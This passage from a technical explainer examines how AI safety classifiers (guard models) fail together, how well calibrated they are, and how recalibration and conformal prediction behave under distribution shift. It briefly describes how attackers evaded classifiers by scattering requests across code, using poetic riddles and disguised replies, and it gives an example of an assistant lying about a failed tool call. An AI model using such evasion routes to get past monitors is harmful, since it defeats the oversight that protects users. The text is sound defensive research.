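Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* by using questions with known answers. They tested four ensembles of three models on 200 text-only radiology questions with four or five options each, and counted a "synchronized failure" whenever all three members chose the same wrong option.

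When the models worked from memory, this happened on 5.9% of the questions on average, or about 12 of the 200. The 34 models in the study averaged 73.5% accuracy. Three independent models with that accuracy would all be wrong on 1.9% of the questions, and would all choose the same wrong option on about 0.2% if they picked at random among the wrong ones.

One ensemble combined Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, large models from three different companies. Wind and colleagues also ran it with all three models given the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology encyclopedia.

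| | From memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the ensemble got wrong | 29 | 26 |
| Wrong answers that were unanimous | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong answers with some disagreement | 15 | 8 |

The passages made the ensemble slightly more accurate but its remaining errors harder to detect. A hospital that sent every split vote to a radiologist would have caught 15 of the 29 errors without the passages but only 8 of the 26 with them. These differences amount to a few questions and could be chance. In an ensemble of three Qwen models of different sizes, unanimous errors instead fell from 15 to 11 with the passages. Still, the effect is plausible because a misleading passage can push every member towards the same wrong option.

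A larger ensemble would not have helped with the worst questions. When answering from memory, all 34 models got one of them wrong, and 33 chose an option that a radiologist had labelled as likely to cause serious harm if a doctor acted on it.

The results come from one small benchmark in one field, and choosing between diagnoses is different from judging whether a request is harmful, so the rates are weak evidence of how often guard models would fail together. The results do show that models from three companies can agree and still be wrong in a substantial number of cases.

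### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is one source of shared errors. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images disagreed less often than networks trained on separate images, although both groups had almost the same error rates. If a random training sample is unusual in some way, it misleads every member trained on it.

Training ensemble members on separate samples doesn't help if all the samples have the same gap. In the example from Feng and colleagues, every function call in training succeeded, so "function calls are safe" is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. Five members with different random weights can all learn it because it is simple and nothing in the data contradicts it. If a call then fails and the assistant lies about it, all five may be confident that the conversation is safe. Collecting ten times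 as many successful calls would make them even more confident.

Wrong labels cause shared errors more directly, since every member learns to reproduce them. If annotators treat questions about a new drug as harmless because their guidelines don't mention it, the members will agree that such questions are safe. The same happens if an LLM supplies the wrong labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the system's classifiers, an activation probe, was trained on scores from a larger classifier, so it can inherit any mistake that the larger classifier makes consistently.

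Pretraining affects members even when their labels and fine-tuning data differ. Gleave and Irving attribute the similarity of their reward models to pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members similar to one another. Using models from several companies should reduce the similarity, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest that some would remain. Goel and colleagues found that the similarity among accurate models was stronger in those trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results suggest that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

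Sometimes the members agree on a wrong verdict because the text they read doesn't contain the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a user who uses a riddle to ask for a hazardous acid, giving the ingredients poetic names. The chatbot replies in the same language. Without the user's message, the reply looks like harmless fantasy, so any number of classifiers that read only the reply could reasonably agree that it is safe.

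### Making the members err differently

Varying the sources of shared error may make ensemble members less likely to err together. Hepburn and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on satellite images taken in different bands of light. They found that such differences in training data can lead the copies to different basins of the loss landscape, where networks make the same mistakes less often. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. With either approach, each member learns from less data or has less capacity, so a more varied ensemble of these weaker members is not necessarily better.

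A developer can also train the members to disagree. All members must fit the labelled data, but the training objective also rewards different verdicts on a second, unlabelled set of conversations. In the function-call example, suppose the unlabelled set includes some calls that failed. One member may still treat every function call as safe. To disagree with it on those conversations while still fitting the labels, another member has to use a different feature, such as whether the assistant's claim matches the result of the call. Only one member then makes an error that both would otherwise have made, so the error shows up as disagreement.

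This can work only if the unlabelled set contains the kind of failure in question. It cannot correct wrong labels, since every member still has to fit them. It may also produce disagreement unrelated to errors. Suppose we add noise with a variance of 0.5 to each member in the example with a correlation of 0.8. Expected disagreement rises from 0.16 to 0.56, but the shared error stays the same and the variance of the mean error rises from 0.84 to 0.94. A fair test of such an ensemble would count the labelled harmful conversations that all members miss at the same false positive rate, rather than measure how much the members disagree.

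Another option is to give the members different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers they had trained for the same task. Two were guard models that read the text of the conversation, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of its size. The third was the activation probe, which read the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the chatbot the system was protecting. They tested the classifiers on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to extract information about weapons, and each classifier's threshold allowed it to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

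The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger guard model's scores than the two guard models' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe with the larger guard model also let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two guard models gave only a modest improvement. The formulas predict a larger gain when members share less of their error.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. On its own, the probe was better than the smaller guard model and nearly as good as the larger one, so the larger guard model may have gained more from the probe partly because the probe was the better classifier. The probe also had the advantage of using a more capable model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the same conversations they tested it on, which inflates the results for every pair,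 though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger guard model.

Giving two ensemble members different information doesn't help if neither has enough. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the chatbot's reply. Attackers got past both by scattering a request across a long piece of code and having the chatbot disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two with a single classifier that reads the message and the reply together. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the pair, and two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. The single classifier's rate was about half the pair's, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The probe does not have this limitation, because the chatbot's activations while it writes its reply also depend on the user's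 message.

These experiments measured how well the averaged score blocks attacks. They did not test whether a gap between the probe's and the guard model's scores identifies conversations that the average gets wrong, which is what a reviewer would need from a disagreement signal. In the final system, this gap would often be unavailable because the second classifier reads only the roughly 5.5% of conversations that the probe sends it, as in the two-stage system that Kramár and colleagues describe. The attacks that the probe most confidently misses therefore get no second score.

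## What does calibration promise, and how well calibrated are guard models?

Many services run only one classifier on most conversations, so they have no disagreement to measure. The only uncertainty signal they get without extra computation is the classifier's own score. If a guard model is calibrated and returns "safe" with 99% confidence on 10,000 conversations, a moderator can expect about 100 of those verdicts to be wrong.

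### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Write $\hat y$ for the verdict, $y$ for the right label and $\hat p$ for the confidence, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own verdict. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No test set contains enough verdicts at a confidence of exactly 0.973 to check calibration at that value, so developers group verdicts with similar confidence into bins. Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 labelled conversations, using two labels and a threshold of 0.5. Its confidence in the label it chooses is never below 0.5, and three bins cover the range from 0.5 to 1.

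| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier has all its points on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, so the guard model is overconfident.

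The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $M$ bins, with $|B_m|$ of the $N$ verdicts in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

The last column of the table adds up to 0.095, so the ECE is 9.5%. Liu and colleagues, who use 15 bins, say that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor calibration.

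The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling, but errors within the same bin can still cancel. For example, suppose every verdict in a bin has 90% confidence. Half of the verdicts are "unsafe" and always right, and the other half are "safe" and right 80% of the time. The bin's accuracy is 90% and its gap is zero, but 20% of the "safe" verdicts are wrong, twice the rate that 90% confidence implies.

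### What goes into a guard model's probability

The first section showed how to turn the logits of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability. Only the difference between them matters. With $d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$,

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

A logit difference of 7, for example, gives a probability of 0.999. The first section derived that a "safe" verdict can be accepted without review only if the probability of "unsafe" is below 0.001, so the logit for "safe" must lead by at least 6.9. Fine-tuning pushes the logits apart because a model that already classifies its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by widening the difference, whether or not its accuracy on new conversations justifies the extra confidence.

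The difference also depends on more than how harmful the text is. When Liu and colleagues gave guard models a single space as input, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the first version of Meta's Llama Guard gave it 75.5%. When the input was only the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell to 18.2%, though the word alone is not a harmful request.

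They then asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge replies that consisted only of a space. After a safe prompt, the average probability of "safe" was about 63%. After an unsafe prompt, it was between 16% and 29%, even though an empty reply can't be harmful. The models were partly classifying the prompt instead of the reply.

### Four ways to recalibrate a score

Developers can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the classifier. Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), divides the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature:

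$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(d/T).$$

The developer takes labelled conversations that the model did not train on, records $d$ for each, and picks the temperature $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood (the average of $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the correct label). A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers an average confidence of 0.98 to about 0.88, 0.80 to 0.67, and 0.60 to 0.55. The ECE falls from 9.5% to about 1%. Because $d/T$ has the same sign as $d$, no verdict changes, and the guard model still makes the same 189 errors.

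Platt scaling fits two numbers to the labelled conversations instead of one:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(a \cdot d + b).$$

The extra number $b$ corrects a bias towards one label. If a guard model labels content "safe" too often, a positive $b$ raises every probability of harm, and some borderline verdicts change from "safe" to "unsafe".

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the labelled conversations by score and writes 1 for each harmful one and 0 for each safe one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the developer replaces both with their average, and continues until the values never fall. For five conversations with the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new conversation gets the value at its score's position in this sequence. The method can correct any smooth or uneven distortion,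 but it needs far more data than the other two methods. It also assigns a probability of zero to any score below the lowest-scoring harmful conversation in the sample, which can be a wide range when there are few examples.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The developer runs the guard model on an input without content, such as a space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's built-in lean. For each real input, the developer divides the probability of each label by its probability for the space and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Llama Guard gives a prompt 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe". Dividing by 75.5% and 24.5% and rescaling gives 33% and 67%, so the verdict flips. In terms of logits, this subtracts the difference for the space, $d_0$, from every score:

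$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(d - d_0).$$

Contextual calibration is therefore Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and a value of $b$ that comes from one empty input. This is risky for a model that is strongly biased toward one label. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of "safe", so contextual calibration would raise a prompt's probability of "unsafe" from 2% to 80%.

### What calibration leaves out

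A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In the running example, 0.1% of a million daily conversations are harmful. A classifier that gives every conversation a 0.001 probability of harm labels each one "safe" with 99.9% confidence and is right 99.9% of the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, but it misses all 1,000 harmful conversations.

Recalibration does not make a classifier better at separating harmful conversations from safe ones either. Temperature scaling of a two-label score is a strictly increasing function of the original score, so it keeps conversations in the same order. If $g$ is such a function, then

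$$S(x) > t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(S(x)) > g(t).$$

After temperature scaling, a developer who sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate will get a different threshold, but the system will flag exactly the same conversations, so recall stays the same. The risk-coverage curve also stays the same, because the conversations furthest from 0.5 before scaling are still the furthest from it afterwards. Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) and contextual calibration also keep conversations in the same order from least to most likely harmful. Isotonic regression never reverses this order, but it can create ties.

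Recalibration helps uses that depend on the confidence value itself. The clearest example is the abstention rule from the first section, where an error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.1, so the system should accept any verdict with at least 90% confidence. Before recalibration, the guard model in the example has 700 verdicts above that level. Accepting them gives a total loss of 84, since 12% are wrong. After recalibration, their confidence is about 0.88, so the rule sends them all to review, for a total loss of 70.

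Calibrated scores also let a moderator estimate without labels how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, by adding up the probabilities of harm over all "safe" verdicts. Calibration makes scores from different classifiers comparable, which matters when averaging them. Otherwise an overconfident guard model can dominate an ensemble's average even if it is no more accurate than the others.

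These uses need probabilities that are accurate in the range where decisions are made, which for missed attacks is close to zero. ECE is a poor measure of accuracy in this range. If the classifier in the running example gave all 100 missed conversations a zero probability of harm, those conversations could raise its ECE by at most 0.01 percentage points. As the previous section explained, measuring such rare errors directly requires a very large labelled sample.

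### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues published the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration in October 2024. They tested nine models, none of them their own, on 12 public datasets. All nine could classify responses, and six could also classify prompts.

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%, so even the best models were above the 10% mark. WildGuard's ECE on prompts was 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another. On a mixed set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The three versions of Llama Guard generally missed harmful content more often than they raised false alarms.

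Liu and colleagues also used prompts containing jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct.) The other five models had ECEs ranging from 40% to 69%.

Most of WildGuard's 34.9-point ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the bin's error rate. Overconfidence can therefore add no more to the ECE than the overall error rate. WildGuard's F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so underconfidence must account for at least 21 points. Underconfidence sends correct verdicts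 to review needlessly, which is much less dangerous than a confident miss, but ECE weights the two equally.

### How much did recalibration help?

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Batch calibration is similar to contextual calibration, but estimates the model's lean from a batch of unlabelled inputs instead of an empty input. Averaging their results over the guard models gives the following ECEs.

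| | Prompts (6 models) | Responses (9 models) |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

The improvements are small. Contextual calibration helped five of the six models on prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, as one might expect from its strong lean towards "safe". On one dataset WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. On two others it fell almost to zero, but these contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them.

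Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset of 450 prompts and applied it to all the others, which put temperature scaling at a disadvantage. When they instead fitted it on 100 examples from the same collection as the test data, the first Llama Guard's ECE on prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from the other dataset. That is a real improvement from very few labels, but an ECE of 19.9% is still poor.

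One temperature can't do much better if a model's two verdicts are unequally reliable. On the same prompts, 44% of which are harmful, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.4% of the safe ones. As a result, about 33% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts. A temperature lowers confidence in both by the same rule, whereas Platt scaling has an extra parameter and could adjust them differently. Liu and colleagues did not test Platt scaling. Platt scaling would also have to be fitted to the right mix of traffic, because a "safe" verdict is far more often right where harmful prompts are rare.

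Another approach is to change the training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) proposes training guard models to be robust to changes in wording, and reports that this cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% after this training.

### Are newer guard models better calibrated?

The broadest comparison from 2026 is in *Safety Reconstructed*, where Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, against 12 others. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of the tokens in the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The difference between the two log-probabilities serves as $d$. Lek and colleagues argue that a model that has to account for the whole text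 will rely less on a few alarming words.

Their results for six of the models show that calibration and ranking are largely unrelated. The ranking measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when harmful examples score above safe ones. The AUPRC figures exclude one dataset that contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC) | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
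|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranks examples best but has the highest ECE of the six. Newer models are not clearly better calibrated, since Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but the negative log-likelihood of Llama Guard 4 is more than three times as high. This measure penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong verdict with 60% confidence adds 0.9 to the total, and one with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9. Llama Guard 4 apparently makes some of its errors with extreme confidence, which ECE barely reflects.

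Lek and colleagues also measured such errors directly, as the share of all examples that a model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. In the three-bin example this share is 8.4%, because 84 of the 1,000 verdicts are both wrong and in the top bin. LLaDA-Guard was among the lowest on both this share and ECE, and Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both. The share is more useful to a moderator than ECE, although it counts a confident false alarm the same as a confident miss.

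LLaDA-Guard's lead calls for caution because its ECE is less than one point better than that of Llama Guard 3, a model from 2024. The comparison also uses raw scores, and a fitted temperature might have narrowed the gap. When Lek and colleagues ran LLaDA-Guard in the ordinary way, by predicting the verdict token, it classified less accurately. They did not report its ECE in that mode, so it is unclear how much of the good calibration comes from the new scoring method. The new method also takes more computation, with three sets of hidden tokens for each of the two labels instead of a single pass.

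ECE figures from different papers are not comparable. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% and Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Lek and colleagues report 15.5%, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.3%. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference on ToxicChat. A guard model's ECE depends partly on its instructions and on how its labels map to "safe" and "unsafe".

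### Reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

Some recent guard models write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one of these, GuardReasoner-VL, with the paper's own new model, ResponseGuard, which returns a probability in a single pass without writing anything. Both can judge images as well as text. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%.

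The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its probabilities at zero or one. When Na set the threshold to allow 1% false positives, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. In the running example, the same drop would reduce the harmful conversations caught from 900 a day to about 90.

This can happen when many conversations have tied scores. Suppose 3% of safe conversations have a score that rounds to 1. Any threshold below 1 flags all of them, which exceeds the budget, and a threshold of 1 flags nothing. Recalibration can't help, because any function of the score gives tied conversations the same new score. A two-stage system that sends conversations with middling scores to a stronger model would also send almost none.

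*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models. With reasoning switched on, one model caught 76.9% of unsafe cases at its default setting but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe cases. The paper also found that in false alarms, the probability of "unsafe" rose steadily to near certainty over the course of the reasoning. This makes sense if the final probability mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. Once the model has written that a request is dangerous, "unsafe" is the obvious next word, even if the reasoning is mistaken.

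One possible remedy is to turn a single guard into a small ensemble by sampling several chains of reasoning and counting their votes. Na's results suggest this would flag few verdicts as uncertain. When he resampled the reasoning, only 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

Na also tested abstention. When ResponseGuard abstained on the half of the cases where it was least confident, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. He attributes this to calibration, but the result depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same with a temperature of 10 and a very poor ECE. The result does show that ResponseGuard's confidence ranks its errors reasonably well, which is what is needed for a review queue. The evidence against reasoning guards is more limited, since Na tested only one and compared it with his own model.

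### Confidence on agent traces

Most guard models were trained on single prompts and responses, but developers increasingly want them to judge agent traces, which are logs of an AI system's actions and tool calls. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on ATBench, a benchmark of such traces, and on two benchmarks that require the guard to apply a written policy. Every publicly available guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these benchmarks. They could not measure the ECE of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' APIs did not return the necessary probabilities.

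Their own model, UniGuard, starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard. They took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent trace. During training, they compared the model's confidence on one form with the average probability it gave the right label on other forms of the same case. They penalised differences greater than 0.05, weighting overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. If the model confidently recognises a dangerous request as a prompt but confidently labels it safe as a tool call, the penalty lowers its confidence in the correct verdict on the prompt. It doesn't lower its confidence in the wrong verdict on the tool call, because that confidence is close to the high probability the model gave the right label on the prompt.

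On ATBench, the ECE fell from 49.2% for the original Qwen3Guard to 7.9% for UniGuard. Training on the same cases without the penalty gave an ECE of 26.4% and almost the same F1, so most of the further drop to 7.9% came from the penalty. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the version trained without the penalty to 22.4%. UniGuard is much better calibrated than the original Qwen3Guard, but it still makes many mistakes, with an F1 of only 66% on ATBench.

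Pham and colleagues then chose a confidence threshold on their development data to accept at least 80% of verdicts, and applied it to the three benchmarks. UniGuard accepted between 73% and 78% of verdicts, close to the target. Without the penalty, the model accepted only 34% to 42%, which would have sent most cases to reviewers. UniGuard's threshold therefore worked roughly as intended on new data, a benefit that calibration can provide but ranking alone cannot.

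The accepted verdicts were better without the penalty, though. On ATBench, their F1 was 87.5%, compared with 75.0% for UniGuard. A model that accepts half as many verdicts can keep the easiest ones, so determining which model ranks its errors better would require comparing the two at the same coverage.

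## Do calibration and statistical guarantees hold when the inputs change?

Developers calibrate a guard model on labelled conversations and then run it on traffic that differs from them. The simplest difference is in the base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful. In many test sets about half the conversations are harmful, while in the running example only one in a thousand is.

### Correcting for the base rate

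Suppose a guard model is calibrated on data that are half harmful, and it gives a conversation a 0.03 probability of being unsafe. The odds of harm, $p/(1-p)$, are then 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the product of two ratios. The first is how often harmful conversations get this score relative to safe ones, and the second is the number of harmful conversations relative to safe ones in the data. The second ratio is 1 in the balanced data, so the first is 0.031. In live traffic, where 0.1% of conversations are harmful, the second ratio is 0.001/0.999. Multiplying it by the same first ratio gives odds of 0.000031, or a probability of about 0.00003.

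In general, if the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability when 0.1% of traffic is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The rule from the first section accepts "safe" at a probability of harm of at most 0.001 and "unsafe" at 0.9 or more. On the balanced scale, those cutoffs are 0.5 and about 0.9999. A developer who applied the rule to the uncorrected scores would review many harmless conversations and accept "unsafe" verdicts that are nearly always wrong.

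Uncorrected scores also produce wrong totals. If the 989,110 "safe" verdicts in the running example had an average uncorrected score of 0.03, adding up the scores would give an estimate of about 29,700 missed harmful conversations, although the service receives only 1,000 harmful conversations a day.

The correction subtracts 6.9 from every logit difference, so, like temperature scaling, it doesn't change recall at a fixed false positive rate.

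It also assumes that only the base rate has changed. Harmful conversations must still get each score as often as they did in the calibration data, and so must safe ones. This fails if the harmful requests in that data are blunt and real users disguise theirs. If disguise makes a score of 0.03 ten times as common among harmful conversations, the right probability is 0.0003. The developer also needs a labelled sample of real traffic to estimate the new base rate, which can change as soon as a group of users starts an attack.

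### Confidence on distorted inputs

When the inputs themselves change, no simple formula gives the new probabilities. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under such changes. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

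Every method tested became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply on heavily distorted ones, though it was still better than no recalibration. Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE under heavy distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

A temperature corrects the average overconfidence on the data used to fit it. Suppose a classifier's logit difference is 4 and the fitted temperature is 2, so its confidence is 88%. If it still produces differences of about 4 on distorted inputs but is right only 70% of the time, its confidence is 18 points too high. An ensemble is partly protected because it averages its members' probabilities. When an unusual input makes the members' scores scatter, their average moves towards 0.5 and the confidence falls. Averaging doesn't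 lower the confidence of errors that the members share.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the width of single networks, but this did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy distortion. Abe and colleagues later found that a wider network could match an ensemble on shifted images. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues chose networks that performed as well as the ensemble, while the doubled networks were less accurate than the ensembles on distorted images.

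These networks are small by current standards, and blurred photographs are a poor proxy for text containing new slang. Still, guard models show the same dependence on the fitting data, as Liu and colleagues found with the first Llama Guard.

### When the model behind a probe changes

An activation probe's inputs can change even when users write the same text. The probe reads the activations of one version of a chatbot, and an updated version produces different activations for that text.

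Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used a language model to turn each of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents the text. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognise toxic comments, then perturbed the test embeddings by growing amounts without retraining the classifier.

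The paper's calibration plots show expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 6.1% to 26.9%. At the largest perturbation, high-confidence predictions were right only 36% of the time. The main text instead reports an ECE that rises from 1.2% to 22.6%, and an accuracy of 56% at 90% confidence. The two sets of figures don't match, but both show confidence far exceeding accuracy.

The classifier's performance dropped to chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring average confidence would barely reveal the failure. A linear classifier's confidence depends on how far its raw score is from zero. A random perturbation adds noise to that score, which can change its sign, and therefore the classification, but does not tend to bring it closer to zero.

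The drift was artificial, and it may have been much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe a perturbation of 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, but their formula for random noise applies 0.02 to each coordinate separately. Over 896 coordinates, this adds up to a vector 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which turns it by about 31°. At the largest setting, 0.15, the noise is 4.5 times as long as the embedding, so little of the original text's information remains. The classifier's failure on such inputs is unsurprising, but it is useful to know that it stays confident when it fails.

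Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real model updates as an open question. Before relying on the probe after an update, a developer can run the old labelled conversations through the updated chatbot and retrain the probe on the new activations, which requires no new labels.

### A guarantee from ranks

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of just one, and the set contains the right label at a rate the developer chooses. This guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, which makes it stronger than a fitted temperature.

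In the usual version, split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Each case gets a nonconformity score, often 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the right label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. With $n$ cases and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 999 cases and a 5% error rate, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score.

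For a new conversation, the set includes every label whose nonconformity score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes labels with a probability of at least 0.3. A conversation with a 0.1 probability of harm gets the set {safe}, and one with a 0.4 probability gets {safe, unsafe}. The system can accept the prediction when the set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

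The proof is a counting argument. The new conversation's nonconformity score for its right label, which the developer can't see, and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 scores in total. If the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The set leaves out the right label only if the new score is above the cut-off, which means that it is among the 50 highest, and the probability of this is 5%.

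Random draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. If new conversations come from a harder source, their scores tend to be higher, so a new score is more likely to be among the top 50 and the set misses the right label more than 5% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, but that quality affects how large, and therefore how useful, the sets are.

The 5% error rate is an average over cases, so the chance of error in a particular case can be higher. In the running example, 5% of a day's traffic is 50,000 conversations, and only 1,000 of the day's conversations are harmful. The guarantee could hold exactly even if every harmful conversation got the set {safe}.

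A developer can fix this problem by calibrating on harmful conversations alone. The sets would then include "unsafe" for at least 95% of harmful conversations, and omit it for about 50 a day at most. But the 95% is still an average over all kinds of harm, so if a new kind makes up 3% of harmful conversations, the system could miss all of it and stay within the guarantee.

A change in the mix of traffic can by itself lower overall coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label. Suppose coverage is 97% for English conversations and 77% for Swahili ones. If 10% of traffic is in Swahili, overall coverage is 95%. If the Swahili share rises to half, it drops to 87%. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, correct for this by training a second classifier to estimate which group each new case belongs to, then giving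 more weight to calibration cases from the most likely groups. The correction can't help with groups missing from the calibration data.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

A more general repair gives each calibration case $x$ a weight equal to the density ratio $r(x)$, which is how much more common such an input is in the new traffic than in the old. When Swahili goes from 10% to 50%, each Swahili case counts five times and each English case about 0.56 times. The cut-off is then the smallest $q$ for which

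$$\frac{\text{total weight of calibration cases with score} \le q}{\text{total weight of all calibration cases} + r(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

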